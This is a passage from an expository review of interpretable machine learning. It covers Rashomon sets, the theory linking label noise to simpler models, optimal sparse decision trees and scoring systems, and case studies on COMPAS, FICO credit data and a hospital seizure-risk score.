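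All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of the people. The classification of the remaining people, more than 500, depended on the choice of model, and most of them had scores close to the cut-off. The full Rashomon set would probably show more disagreement. Singh and Castillo used the models that a time-limited search returned, and those models also had to meet conditions on fairness and on how each factor could affect the score. Marx and colleagues instead searched for the models that disagreed most.

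### Choosing within the set

Rudin and her colleagues see this variety as an opportunity, because an organisation can choose a fairer or more sensible model from the set and lose little accuracy, at least if conditions in use resemble those in testing. Once a program has listed every model in the set, it can check each one against a second criterion, such as fairness.

In their Catalan models, for example, Singh and Castillo required that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a person's risk score. The point systems that met this condition were right about 64.6% of the people released in 2019, compared with 63.6% for boosted trees under the same condition. The boosted trees had higher balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people who reoffended and people who did not, at 70.7% compared with 70.0% for the point systems.

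The evidence on fairness is weaker. A search among models within one point of the best reduced the largest gap in error rates between groups to about five points on the 2019 releases. Without that search, the average gaps were already 2.5 points for false alarms and 5.9 for missed cases.

Singh and Castillo also propose giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces. Compared with a single point system, this policy reduced false alarms from 43% to 28% of the people who did not reoffend, but raised missed cases from 17% to 31% of those who did. Among the 2019 releases, that amounts to about 200 fewer false alarms and about 77 more missed cases. Singh and Castillo defend the policy on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant, but acknowledge that it reduces public safety.

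Woźnica and colleagues warn that an organisation can also misuse the freedom to choose between models through "x-hacking", which means selecting a model because its explanation is convenient. In their example, two loan models are equally accurate, but one attributes a refusal mainly to income and the other to credit history. A lender could choose the model whose explanation it prefers to give.

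## The argument that many good models include a simple one

Programs can list every good small tree for some datasets, but nobody can list every model that a flexible method might produce. Rudin and her colleagues therefore also argue from theory that an accurate simple model probably exists, before anyone has looked for it. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Noise in the outcomes raises the share of models that are near-best.
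2. When many models are near-best, some of them are mathematically simple.
3. People can understand a mathematically simple model.
4. A model that is near-best on the training data is near-best on new cases.

If all four hold, a noisy problem has an understandable model about as accurate as the best black box.

### How noise narrows the gap between two models

The simplest kind of noise flips each yes-or-no outcome with some probability ρ below one half. Suppose that a model is wrong on a share e of cases before the flips. Afterwards it is wrong on two groups of cases: those it already got wrong and whose outcome stayed the same, e(1 − ρ), and those it got right and whose outcome flipped, (1 − e)ρ. The total is

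new error = e(1 − 2ρ) + ρ

Semenova, Rudin and Parr give this derivation in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), the final version of their 2019 paper. The added ρ is the same for every model, so the gap between any two models shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ρ:

| Flip rate ρ | Error of model A | Error of model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| 0.1 | 18% | 22% | 4 points |
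| 0.2 | 26% | 29% | 3 points |
| 0.4 | 42% | 43% | 1 point |

On average, the flips never change which model is better, but they bring more models within a fixed tolerance. With a tolerance of three points, model B is outside the Rashomon set without noise and inside it when ρ is 0.2. In general, a tolerance of θ on the noisy outcomes includes the same models as a tolerance of θ/(1 − 2ρ) on the clean ones. The set therefore cannot shrink, and it grows only if some model falls between those two tolerances on the clean outcomes.

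Whether the smaller gap is real depends on where the noise comes from. If the flips stand for luck, such as whether a released prisoner happens to find work, then model A is right about only three more people in a hundred. If clerks wrote down the wrong outcome for one person in five, model A is still right about five more people in a hundred, but the faulty records make the gap look like three. Errors of that kind make a simple model look more competitive than it is. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real-world datasets are noisy, and names clerical errors as one likely cause.

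The effect of noise also depends on the loss function. With squared error, noise in a numerical outcome adds the same amount to every model's expected loss, so the gaps between models do not change. The ellipsoid of good linear regressions therefore has the same volume however noisy the outcomes are. Outcome noise enlarges this set only if the analyst sets the tolerance as a percentage of the best loss.

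### From noise to a simpler class

Semenova, Chen and colleagues describe a less direct way in which noise leads to simple models, through its effect on the analyst's decisions. Noise first makes the loss more variable. A model with error rate e has a loss of 1 on a share e of cases and 0 on the rest, so the variance of its loss is e(1 − e), which is largest when e is one half. Label flips push every error rate towards one half. At ρ = 0.2, an error rate of 10% becomes 26%, and the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.192. The researchers prove similar results for noise that affects some cases more than others, and for two groups whose normal distributions move closer together.

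A more variable loss makes the training data a less reliable guide. Let n be the number of training cases, N the number of models in the true Rashomon set and σ² the largest variance among them. With a probability of at least 95%, no model in that set has a loss on new cases that exceeds its training loss by more than

(2/3n) · ln(20N) + √(2σ² · ln(20N)/n)

With 1,000 cases and a million models, this limit rises from 6.6 to 9.2 percentage points when the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.192. A higher upper limit does not prove that models overfit more. But as the researchers added noise to four datasets, CART trees of a fixed depth did overfit more, as measured by the gap between training and validation accuracy.

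An analyst who sees such a gap will usually switch to a simpler class of models. The researchers simulated this choice with cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. As they added noise, cross-validation led them to shallower CART trees and boosted models with fewer trees.

Finally, a simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio. The researchers calculated ratios on 19 datasets, for trees of depth one to seven or linear models with one to four inputs, and found that the ratios fell as the class became more complex. They also prove that shallower trees have a larger ratio under two main conditions. Every leaf of every good tree must classify clearly more cases correctly than incorrectly, and the dataset must include enough weak inputs, meaning that no tree built only from them is good. Adding a level of questions then multiplies the number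 of bad trees by more than the number of good ones.

The ratio rises in this last step because the analyst has discarded bad models without adding any good ones. The case for simple models therefore depends on the cross-validation step, which shows that a simpler class can predict better than a more complex class of the same type. But the simpler class may not be simple enough to interpret. A boosted model with 200 trees is simpler than one with 500, but both are too large for a person to read.

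Another of their experiments is more direct because it kept the model class fixed. On 12 datasets, the researchers flipped up to 25% of the outcomes, made 25 random versions at each noise level, and used TreeFARMS to count the good trees of limited depth. On average, both the number of good trees and the Rashomon ratio rose with the noise. Datasets that were already noisy, such as COMPAS and FICO, also had more good trees than clean ones such as the car evaluations. The researchers acknowledge that experiments support the link between noise and large Rashomon sets more than theorems do. Their one direct proof that noise raises the ratio is for ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights), with noise in the inputs rather than the outcomes.

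The link also fails in a simple case. Semenova, Rudin and Parr consider two equally common groups whose values on a single input follow normal distributions with the same spread. Each model is a cut-off that assigns higher values to one group and lower values to the other. If the groups are far apart, any cut-off in the gap between them works well. If they overlap almost completely, all cut-offs work about equally badly. The set of good cut-offs was smallest when the group averages were about two standard deviations apart, where the best cut-off is wrong in about 16% of cases. So as clean data become noisier, the set first shrinks and then grows. The researchers checked this numerically but have not proved it.

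Rudin and colleagues accept that clean data can have large Rashomon sets too. Their example is MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It has little noise, but its classes are so far apart that almost any method does well.

### How much simpler the best model becomes

Boner, Chen and colleagues, in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning* (2024), put a figure on the effect. Suppose that a method looks for the tree with the lowest sum of its error rate and a penalty λ for each leaf. When outcomes flip at rate ρ, the method minimises (1 − 2ρ) · error + ρ + λ · leaves, where "error" is the error on the clean outcomes. Neither dropping the constant ρ nor dividing by 1 − 2ρ changes which tree wins, so the method in effect minimises

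error + [λ/(1 − 2ρ)] · leaves

With a penalty of one percentage point per leaf and ρ = 0.2, the effective penalty is 1.67 points. The method would add a leaf that lowers the clean error by 1.5 points if it were trained on clean data, but it leaves that leaf out when trained on noisy data. At ρ = 0.25, the effective penalty is twice the original.

It follows that the best tree on noisy outcomes is no more complex than the best tree on clean ones. This holds on average over all possible flips, but a particular noisy dataset may be an exception. Boner and colleagues prove a similar result for the Rashomon set. If noise makes the best clean tree sufficiently worse than the trees that enter the set because of the noise, then all of those new trees are simpler than the best clean tree.

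Neither result shows that simpler models lose no accuracy. Boner and colleagues also prove that when noise makes the selected tree simpler, that tree has a higher error on the clean outcomes. The simpler tree is selected because the accuracy another leaf would add is too small to outweigh the analyst's penalty for it. If the penalty is zero, the formula implies no simplification. For that case, the researchers propose a different mechanism, in which noise weakens strong inputs faster than weak ones, so more inputs come close to the best. They expect this to enlarge the Rashomon set.

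Very small trees can suffice in practice. Boner and colleagues report that trees with 4 to 10 leaves reach black-box accuracy on eight datasets about reoffending and credit, with five leaves each for COMPAS and FICO.

### The packing theorem

The second premise, that a large Rashomon set contains simple models, rests on a theorem by Semenova, Rudin and Parr. They take a complex class and a simpler class inside it, such as all decision trees and all trees with at most eight leaves. They also need a distance between models, which measures how much their predictions differ. For yes-or-no predictions, it can be the share of cases on which two models disagree. The theorem has two main assumptions:

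- **Closeness:** every model in the Rashomon set of the complex class has a simple model within a distance δ of it.
- **Smoothness:** two models at a distance δ from each other differ in loss by at most Kδ, where K is a fixed number.

Let B be the packing number of the Rashomon set, which is the largest number of models one can pick from the set so that every two are more than 2δ apart. The theorem states that the set contains at least B simple models. It also gives a standard bound on the difference between each simple model's training loss and its loss on new cases.

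If B models are all more than 2δ apart from one another, and each has a simple model within δ of it, then there must be at least B different simple models. No simple model can be within δ of two of the B models, because those two would then be at most 2δ apart.

The proof has a small gap because it doesn't show that the simple models themselves meet the tolerance. If a complex model is only just inside the set, the simple model near it may be just outside. By smoothness, the simple model's loss is at most Kδ higher than its neighbour's, so it belongs to the set with the slightly larger tolerance θ + Kδ. Another way to close the gap is to require that the set contain a ball, which is every model within δ of some central model. The simple model in that ball is then in the set. Rudin explains the argument in terms of such balls in her 2025 essay.

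The argument depends mostly on the closeness assumption. Suppose that the best complex model is wrong in 25% of cases and that some small tree agrees with it on 98% of cases. The two disagree on only 2% of cases, so the tree is wrong in at most 27%. If the tolerance is two points, the Rashomon set contains the tree. The size of the set doesn't matter here, because the calculation needs only one complex model in the set with a simple model nearby, and the best model is always in the set.

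The size of the Rashomon set matters when the simple models are so far apart that Kδ exceeds the tolerance. A wide set may still contain a ball big enough to include a simple model. But a set can hold a vast number of models and be too thin for such a ball, like the ellipsoid for linear regression when two inputs are nearly identical.

Anyone who doubts that simple models can match complex ones will therefore doubt the closeness assumption too. Rudin and colleagues defend the assumption as reasonable because a single deeper tree can reproduce any boosted model exactly, and large enough trees can approximate any function. But the tree may have to be very large. Semenova, Rudin and Parr list a standard result for functions that, like trees, give one constant answer in each of N regions. When such a function approximates a smooth function of d inputs, its error is at most a constant times N^(−1/d).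 With ten inputs, halving that limit takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many regions. A tree may need far fewer if only a few inputs matter, but the general result doesn't guarantee that a tree small enough to fit on an index card will be close.

Closeness also fails if the complex class can memorise the training data. If its best model makes no training errors and every small tree misclassifies at least a quarter of the training cases, no small tree agrees with that model on more than three quarters of them. Rudin and colleagues therefore make an exception for trees so deep that they overfit.

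### Similar results from different methods

Semenova, Rudin and Parr also give a version of the argument that does not need closeness. It assumes that the simple class is a random sample of the complex class. If a share r of the complex class is in the Rashomon set, the chance that none of S randomly chosen models is in the set is about (1 − r)^S. With 100,000 simple models, a share of 0.0053% would give a more than 99% chance that at least one is in the set.

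The researchers call the random sample artificial, and their measurements show how unrealistic it is. They estimated Rashomon ratios on 38 public datasets, using trees of depth seven as a stand-in for all the models that five common methods could produce. The largest ratio was about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. At that ratio, a random sample would need roughly 10³⁹ models to include a good one. Small trees do well in practice because training methods fit them to the data instead of choosing them at random.

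Most of that tiny number comes from how the researchers counted. For each split of the data, they drew 250,000 trees with random questions and let the training data decide the answer in each leaf. A tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, and in the full class each leaf could give either answer, so they multiplied the share of good trees by (1/2)¹²⁸, which is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Dividing their published ratios by this factor recovers the share of sampled trees that came within five points of the best training accuracy:

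| Dataset | Sampled trees that were near-best |
|---|---|
| Credit card default | 100% |
| Congressional votes | 75% |
| Mammographic masses | 47% |
| Wheat seeds | 6% |
| Breast cancer (Wisconsin) | 0.8% |
| Banknotes | 0.03% |
| Eye state | None |

On 13 of the 38 datasets, the sample contained no near-best tree. The researchers then compared the ratios with the accuracy of logistic regression, CART, random forests, gradient-boosted trees and support vector machines (which separate two classes with a flexible boundary). Wherever the ratio was large, the five methods scored within about five points of each other, and their test accuracy was close to their training accuracy. Where it was small, the methods differed widely on some datasets, such as eye state, and did about equally well on others, such as the banknotes.

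The researchers derive an easy test from this. If an analyst runs several different methods and they perform alike, a search for a simpler model is probably worth the effort. The test is sensible, but the evidence behind it is coarse, because five points is a wide tolerance for a claim about negligible losses. If 78% of borrowers repay, even a rule that predicts repayment for everyone is within five points of a model that is right 82% of the time. And if logistic regression performs as well as boosted trees, the analyst already has a fairly simple model and doesn't need a theory to infer that one exists.

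### Why the number of good models can mislead

The Rashomon ratio depends on how much weight the analyst gives each model. *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (2024) relates the size of the set to a particular probability measure. Semenova, Rudin and Parr weight all models equally unless they say otherwise, and the ratio then depends on which columns are in the table. They tested this on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which have about six important inputs. Adding columns of random numbers lowered the ratio, and adding copies of the important columns raised it. Neither change makes the best small tree more or less accurate on new patients.

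A large Rashomon set is not necessary for a good simple model. On the congressional votes, TreeFARMS found only one tree within its tolerance, and that tree was small. (The same dataset has one of the largest ratios in the table above, because the two studies used different tolerances and different classes of tree.)

A large Rashomon set can still lack a simple model, even when the outcomes are noisy. Suppose that a table has 20 yes-or-no inputs, each as random as a coin toss, and that the outcome is yes when an odd number of them are yes, except that 20% of the outcomes are then flipped. The best rule is wrong in 20% of cases. A tree that leaves out at least one input on every path is wrong in half of them, because the missing input decides whether the count is odd or even. A tree that matches the best rule needs 2²⁰ leaves, more than a million. The tree can test the inputs in any order,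 so an enormous number of such trees exist, and all of them are in the Rashomon set, but none is small. The noise only narrows the gap in error between small trees and the best rule from 50 percentage points to 30.

Tables about people probably contain few rules like this one. If so, that is a fact about people and how organisations record them, not a consequence of the noise. Rudin and colleagues make an exception for complicated functions without noise, and they use it to explain why imitating a black box is harder than replacing it. The outputs of a black box contain no noise, so a simple imitation has to reproduce a complicated function in detail. A model of the real outcomes has to capture only the patterns visible through the noise.

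### Simple in mathematics and simple to read

The odd-or-even rule can be stated in one sentence, but a decision tree needs a million leaves to represent it, so a model's simplicity depends partly on the form it is written in. Semenova, Rudin and Parr use a different notion of simplicity, comparing classes of models by their VC dimension or their covering number, which is the smallest number of models needed for every member of the class to be close to at least one of them. Both measure how much choice a class offers. A class that contains only one fixed neural network offers no choice, so its VC dimension is zero and its covering number is one, even though nobody can read the network.

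Some of the theoretical results concern kinds of simplicity that would hardly help a person understand the model. Boner and colleagues prove that, for linear models with a particular loss, noise in the inputs acts like a penalty on the squares of the weights. Such a penalty shrinks the weights but rarely sets any to zero, so a model with 2,000 weights will usually keep them all. Rudin illustrates the packing argument by replacing a polynomial with one of lower degree, but even a polynomial of degree three in 20 inputs can have 1,771 terms.

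An analyst can avoid this problem by choosing a simple class that people can read, such as trees with at most eight leaves. The packing theorem allows any choice of class. But a stricter limit leaves fewer simple models to approximate the complex ones, so the closeness condition becomes harder to satisfy. Even a strict limit does not guarantee understanding, because people often misread the housing tree in the experiment by Bell and colleagues.

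### From training data to new cases

Semenova, Rudin and Parr use a standard limit for a class with a finite number S of models. With a probability of at least 95%, no model's error rate on new cases exceeds its error rate on the n training cases by more than √((ln S + ln 40)/2n). For the 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four with 20 yes-or-no inputs, the limit is 15 percentage points for 1,000 training cases, 5 points for 10,000 and 1.5 points for 100,000. These are worst cases, and the actual difference is usually much smaller. Still, a tolerance of one point is well below the 15-point limit guaranteed for 1,000 cases.

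Noise supports the first premise of the argument by bringing more models within the tolerance, but it weakens the last premise by making training loss a less reliable sign of how a model will perform. Once an analyst has found a simple model, they can check the last premise by comparing that model with the black box on fresh test cases. This will show whether the simple model is nearly as accurate, at least for cases of the same kind.

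### Noise that better data would remove

Semenova, Chen and colleagues give examples of the chance events that make outcomes noisy, such as whether a person finds a new job or how someone's genes interact with their diet. An organisation could record some of these. Outcome noise is whatever the current columns leave undetermined, so a table with more informative columns has less of it. In the two-model example, new columns that reduced ρ from 0.2 to 0.05 would widen the gap from 3 points to 4.5, even if they did nothing else. A tie between simple and complex models on the current table is therefore weak evidence that they would tie on a table with better inputs.

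This objection has limits. Many of the chance events that affect reoffending happen after the court has made its prediction, so no court could record them in advance. Semenova, Rudin and Parr mention joining a job training programme and meeting criminal associates after release. They argue that many small events of this kind add up to roughly normal distributions that overlap heavily, which is one situation in which the Rashomon set is large. Better columns can also help a simple model as much as a complex one, as Rudin's experience with the manhole data suggests.

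Billa and colleagues found in a benchmark that noise, as they measured it, degraded most methods similarly. Flipping outcomes should have nearly the same effect. At ρ = 0.1, the better model's error in the earlier example rises by eight points and the worse model's by seven. Their finding is therefore compatible with a narrower gap between models, but it does not support the further idea that noise especially harms flexible methods by making them overfit.

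### What the researchers infer

Semenova, Rudin and Parr have proved that simple models exist under stated conditions. They hypothesize that real datasets often have large Rashomon sets, and conjecture that these sets commonly overlap with simple classes in the way the theorems require. They think mathematics alone cannot settle these two claims, which concern the datasets that people happen to collect, so they turned to experiments.

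Rudin and colleagues make a stronger claim to policymakers than the theorems support. They write that someone who knows only that the process is noisy can determine, before seeing any data, whether simpler models that perform well will exist. But noise with ρ = 0.01 would shrink a five-point gap only to 4.9 points, and no amount of noise short of pure chance guarantees that a simple model is close to the best one.

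Their practical advice is more cautious. They recommend that an analyst first train black boxes to see what accuracy is possible, then try to match it with recent interpretable methods. They want courts and similar bodies to use interpretable models by default where outcomes are noisy and such models have performed well in tests on similar problems. The theory therefore gives an analyst a reason to search for a simple model, but the analyst still has to compare models on test data to find out whether the search has succeeded.

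## Sparse decision trees, rule lists and scoring systems

The smallest interpretable models in common use are decision trees with a few leaves, rule lists and scoring systems. A rule list is a chain of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the prediction. A scoring system adds up a few whole-number points. Experts wrote such models by hand long before machine learning, and for decades the programs that fitted them to data used approximate methods. Newer programs can often find the best model of a given size, or come very close. If an analyst has the best small tree, any remaining accuracy gap on the training data comes from the size limit rather than a poor search.

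### Where greedy splitting fails

CART builds a tree from the top down. At each point it tries every available question and keeps the one that leaves the two resulting groups purest. The usual measure is Gini impurity, which for a group of n cases with a share p of yes outcomes is 2np(1 − p). It is zero when all outcomes in the group agree and largest when they are evenly split. CART is called greedy because it picks the best immediate question and never revisits that choice.

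A small invented example shows the weakness. Suppose there are 200 cases and three yes-or-no inputs, A, B and C, with 50 cases for each combination of A and B. The outcome is yes when exactly one of A and B is yes (exclusive-or). C is a weak clue that matches the outcome in 60% of the cases in each combination. Before any split, the impurity is 100.

| First question | Yes outcomes when the answer is yes | Yes outcomes when the answer is no | Impurity after the split |
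|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 |
| B | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 |
| C | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 96 |

CART therefore splits on C first. Within each half, splitting on A or B still brings no improvement, so a greedy tree with two levels of splits is wrong in 40% of cases. A tree that splits on A and then B has four leaves and makes no errors. CART could also reach zero errors if the analyst forced it to keep splitting without gain, but it would need a third level and eight leaves.

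Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) prove in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* that, for any depth limit, there are datasets on which a greedy tree is barely more accurate than random guessing while another tree of the same depth is almost always right.

### Searching for the best small tree

GOSDT, a program that Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) presented in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, scores trees in the same way as TreeFARMS and looks for the one with the lowest value of

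error rate + λ × number of leaves

With λ = 0.01, the four-leaf tree in the example scores 0.04. The greedy tree that stops after splitting on C scores 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.42.

The program breaks the search into subproblems and finds the best subtree for one group of cases in each. It keeps an upper and a lower bound for every group. The upper bound is the score if the group became a single leaf. The lower bound is the penalty for one leaf plus the same unavoidable errors that TreeFARMS counts.

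Each possible question divides a group in two, and adding the bounds of the two parts gives bounds for that question. If no tree that starts with one question can score below 0.32, and some tree that starts with another scores 0.30 or lower, the program drops every tree that starts with the first. As it solves the smaller groups, it tightens the bounds on the larger ones. When the two bounds for the whole dataset meet, it has found a tree and proved that no other scores lower. If the analyst stops it early, the gap between the bounds is the most by which the best tree could beat the one found so far.

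GOSDT also stores the result for each subproblem, labeled by the cases in it rather than the questions that led to it. "Over 60, then smoker" selects the same people as "smoker, then over 60", so GOSDT solves that subproblem only once. An earlier program, DL8.5, repeats the work when different questions select the same group.

### What exact search gains over CART

The largest comparison is *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* by van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024). They used 109 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and between 250 and 100,000 cases, and tuned the size of both the optimal and the greedy trees. At the same depth limit, optimal trees were more accurate than greedy trees on new cases by an average of 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. Babbar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the gap reached ten points on some datasets.

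CART without a depth limit was slightly more accurate than the optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times as large. Earlier studies had contradicted each other because some limited CART's depth and others did not. Rudin herself said in 2018 that, according to published reports, one company's optimal trees were often no better than CART.

These results weaken her objection that Breiman's CART trees understated what a simple tree could do. If he let his trees grow freely, as is usual with CART, exact search would probably have made them smaller rather than more accurate. Even a two-point gain in accuracy would have left most of the nine-point gap between the tree and the forest on the letters data.

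Experiments mostly did not support two common worries about exact search: that it overfits, and that CART matches it given enough data. Exact search overfitted small samples only when the researchers did not tune tree size. On artificial data generated from an eight-leaf tree, CART needed 11 leaves to match that tree, and CART with the correct depth limit did not get past 98% accuracy. On electricity price records, with 10,000 training cases, an optimal eight-leaf tree was about as accurate as a CART tree with over a hundred leaves. With still more cases, CART trees of unlimited size became more accurate than the eight-leaf trees, but they grew far too large for anyone to read.

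### Turning points into a probability

Scoring systems are older than decision trees. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners between 0 and 21 points to predict whether they would succeed on parole, and doctors still use scores such as Apgar's for newborn babies. The traditional way to fit a scoring system to data is to run a logistic regression and round its weights, which can badly distort the model. In an example from *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022), a regression that penalises large weights returns 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding these to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 removes half of the inputs and gives the rest equal weight.

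RiskSLIM, by Berk Ustun and Rudin, searches directly for the whole-number weights with the best fit, with a penalty for each input used. Rudin's 2018 paper prints a score that it produced for the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 |
| A prior arrest for a local ordinance offence | 1 |
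| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them for a local ordinance offence, gets one point for age and one for the arrests. The model converts a total score s into a probability with

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − 1)))

For s = 2, the predicted risk of arrest is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73.1%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by e, about 2.7. In practice, a user would read the risk from a printed table.

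RiskSLIM's search is slow. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it did not finish within 15 minutes on the FICO loan data when the score could use more than one input. Their program, FasterRisk, first finds good weights without requiring whole numbers. It then swaps inputs one at a time to find other sets that fit about as well. Finally, it multiplies each set's weights by various constants, rounds them to whole numbers, and keeps the result that fits best.

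The multiplier, m, lets the points represent finer differences in risk, because the formula divides the total by m. One FasterRisk score estimates the risk that a breast lesion is malignant. A 50-year-old whose lesion has an irregular shape gets four points for shape and one for age, if the lesion's edge is neither sharply defined nor spiky, and the printed table lists a risk of 65.4% for that total. The table's figures imply that m is about 3.1, so each point multiplies the odds by only about 1.4. FasterRisk finished within minutes and ranked new cases better than RiskSLIM did, even when RiskSLIM had an hour to run.

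### A three-rule list and COMPAS

The best-known example of a small model matching a black box comes from Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. Their program, CORELS, searches for the best rule list in much the same way as GOSDT searches for trees. They applied it to records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected on 6,907 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The task was to predict who would face a new charge within two years. A typical result was:

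1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

In ten rounds of testing on held-out cases, the rule lists correctly predicted whether a defendant would face a new charge 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was correct 66.0% of the time when the researchers counted its medium and high scores as predictions of a new charge. Accuracy varied by almost two points between rounds, so the two methods tied. CORELS found its best list within a second and took about a minute to prove that no list had a better score.

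This is good evidence that COMPAS, whose questionnaire has more than 130 items, was no more accurate in Broward County than a few facts about age and criminal record. The comparison slightly favours the rule list, because CORELS learned from Broward County's records, whereas experts had designed COMPAS beforehand. On the other hand, Rudin points out that clerks make typing errors, and a long questionnaire gives them more chances to do so. Tests on clean data don't measure this effect. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 items will contain at least one mistake.

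The rule list also helped explain a disputed result. ProPublica had reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. The rule list did the same, although it does not use race. Black defendants in these records were younger on average and had longer criminal histories, which could account for the pattern in both models. Whether either model is fair is a separate question, but people can debate it more easily when they can see the rules.

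The Broward data are weaker evidence about the accuracy gap in general. Eight other methods, including random forests, boosting and CART, did about as well as CORELS, so exact search gained no measurable accuracy over a greedy tree. All nine methods used the same 13 yes-or-no inputs, derived from six original columns, and a list that used only age and prior offences was also about as accurate as COMPAS. With so little information in the table, a flexible model could find few patterns that a short list would miss.

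### The FICO challenge

The FICO loan data are a harder test because they have 23 columns on each borrower's credit history. FICO ran its competition in 2018 with Google and several universities. According to Rudin and colleagues, the organisers believed that no accurate interpretable model existed for these data. GOSDT took 8.1 seconds to find a seven-leaf tree that correctly classified about 72% of both the training and test cases. A GAM with 11 inputs reached 72.4%. The best black box the researchers trained was a support vector machine with 72.7%, followed by boosted trees with 72.3% and a neural network with 72.2%.

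The small tree therefore came within about a point of the black boxes, and even that difference may be chance because the tree was tested on a single split of the data. However, accuracy is a lenient measure here. A seven-leaf tree can assign at most seven levels of risk, so it can't rank borrowers within a leaf, which a lender may need to do to adjust interest rates to risk.

Rudin and colleagues also observe that the dataset seems to contain a difficult group of borrowers, about half of whom defaulted. They take success on these data as a sign that interpretable models would do well on many other problems. It is at least as reasonable to infer the opposite, because the theory expects simple and complex models to perform about equally well when outcomes are hard to predict. The result is therefore weaker evidence about a lender's full range of applicants, many of whom are easier to classify.

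### A score for seizures in hospital

The 2HELPS2B score is the most prominent medical model to come out of this research. Some very ill patients have seizures that only an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, can reveal. Continuous monitoring is expensive, so hospitals need to know who is at risk. Aaron Struck, a neurologist, and colleagues including Ustun and Rudin used RiskSLIM to build the score from more than 5,000 EEG recordings made at three American hospitals. They published it in *JAMA Neurology* in 2017.

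The score's name is a mnemonic for its six items. Brief bursts of rhythmic activity are worth two points, and each of the other five items, such as a previous seizure or a pattern that repeats more than twice a second, is worth one. The formula for risk is the same as for the arrest score, except that it subtracts 3 instead of 1. A patient with a previous seizure and a fast repeating pattern has two points and a risk of 1/(1 + e¹), or 27%. The researchers reported an AUC of 0.82, and Struck and colleagues validated the score on further patients in 2020.

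The example shows that doctors will accept a model they can memorise and that such a model can rank patients well. Measuring the accuracy gap would require comparing its AUC of 0.82 with that of a black box trained on the same recordings. A trained reader must also do the difficult work of recognising the patterns in the EEG before anyone can add up the points, so the score simplifies only the last step of the judgement.

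### Wide tables and slow searches

Most exact programs accept only yes-or-no inputs, so the analyst has to turn a number such as income into many questions of the form "is income at most x?". Keeping every possible threshold makes a table far wider, as McTavish, Zhong and colleagues (2021) report in *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles*:

| Dataset | Original columns | Yes-or-no columns |
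|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 7 | 134 |
| FICO | 23 | 1,917 |
| Reoffending in the Netherlands | 9 | 53,890 |

With all thresholds included and a depth limit of five, GOSDT and DL8.5 exceeded either the 30-minute time limit or the 125-gigabyte memory limit on all seven datasets tested.

Using fewer thresholds can reduce accuracy. One shortcut drops any threshold that falls between two neighbouring cases with the same outcome. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset with two inputs on which this shortcut lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. An analyst who has discarded useful thresholds may then blame the tree for errors caused by the data preparation.

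McTavish and colleagues respond with threshold guessing, which uses a black box to choose the questions. They train boosted trees, list every threshold the trees use, and remove the least important one. They then retrain and repeat until training accuracy drops. GOSDT searches only the remaining thresholds. This cut running times by orders of magnitude with little change in accuracy.

The method comes with a guarantee about training error:

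tree's error − boosted model's error ≤ λ × (M − number of leaves in the tree)

Here M is the number of leaves in the smallest single tree that reproduces the predictions of the boosted model retrained on the reduced table. If λ is 0.001, M is 60 and the chosen tree has 10 leaves, the tree is at most five points worse. This bound is reassuring only when M is small, and M may be large for a complicated black box. The paper also reports that a poor boosted model leads to a poor tree.

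Babbar and colleagues examined many near-optimal trees and noticed that greedy choices do the most harm near the top of a tree and little near the leaves. To speed up the search, their program SPLIT therefore tries all combinations of questions only for the first few levels and judges each combination by how well a greedy method completes it. It then replaces the greedy lower parts with optimal ones. In the exclusive-or example, looking one level ahead is enough. SPLIT tries A first, the greedy step then picks B, and the resulting tree makes no errors.

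On data about bicycle rentals in Washington, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds, and their results on test cases were similar. A faster variant, LicketySPLIT, usually took about a second. Heile and colleagues use a modified version to complete the trees in PRAXIS. Doubling the number of columns roughly quadruples LicketySPLIT's running time but can multiply the work of an exact search to depth five by 32.

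These programs largely solve the speed problem, but small trees are still poor at adding up many small influences. When van der Linden and colleagues generated outcomes from a weighted sum of the inputs, CART trees with no size limit were more accurate than small optimal trees but needed many more leaves. Scoring systems handle sums easily, and they can also approximate curves if each input has several thresholds, each with its own points. Liu and colleagues note that such a score is in effect a generalized additive model with steps in place of smooth curves.

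## Additive models such as explainable boosting machines

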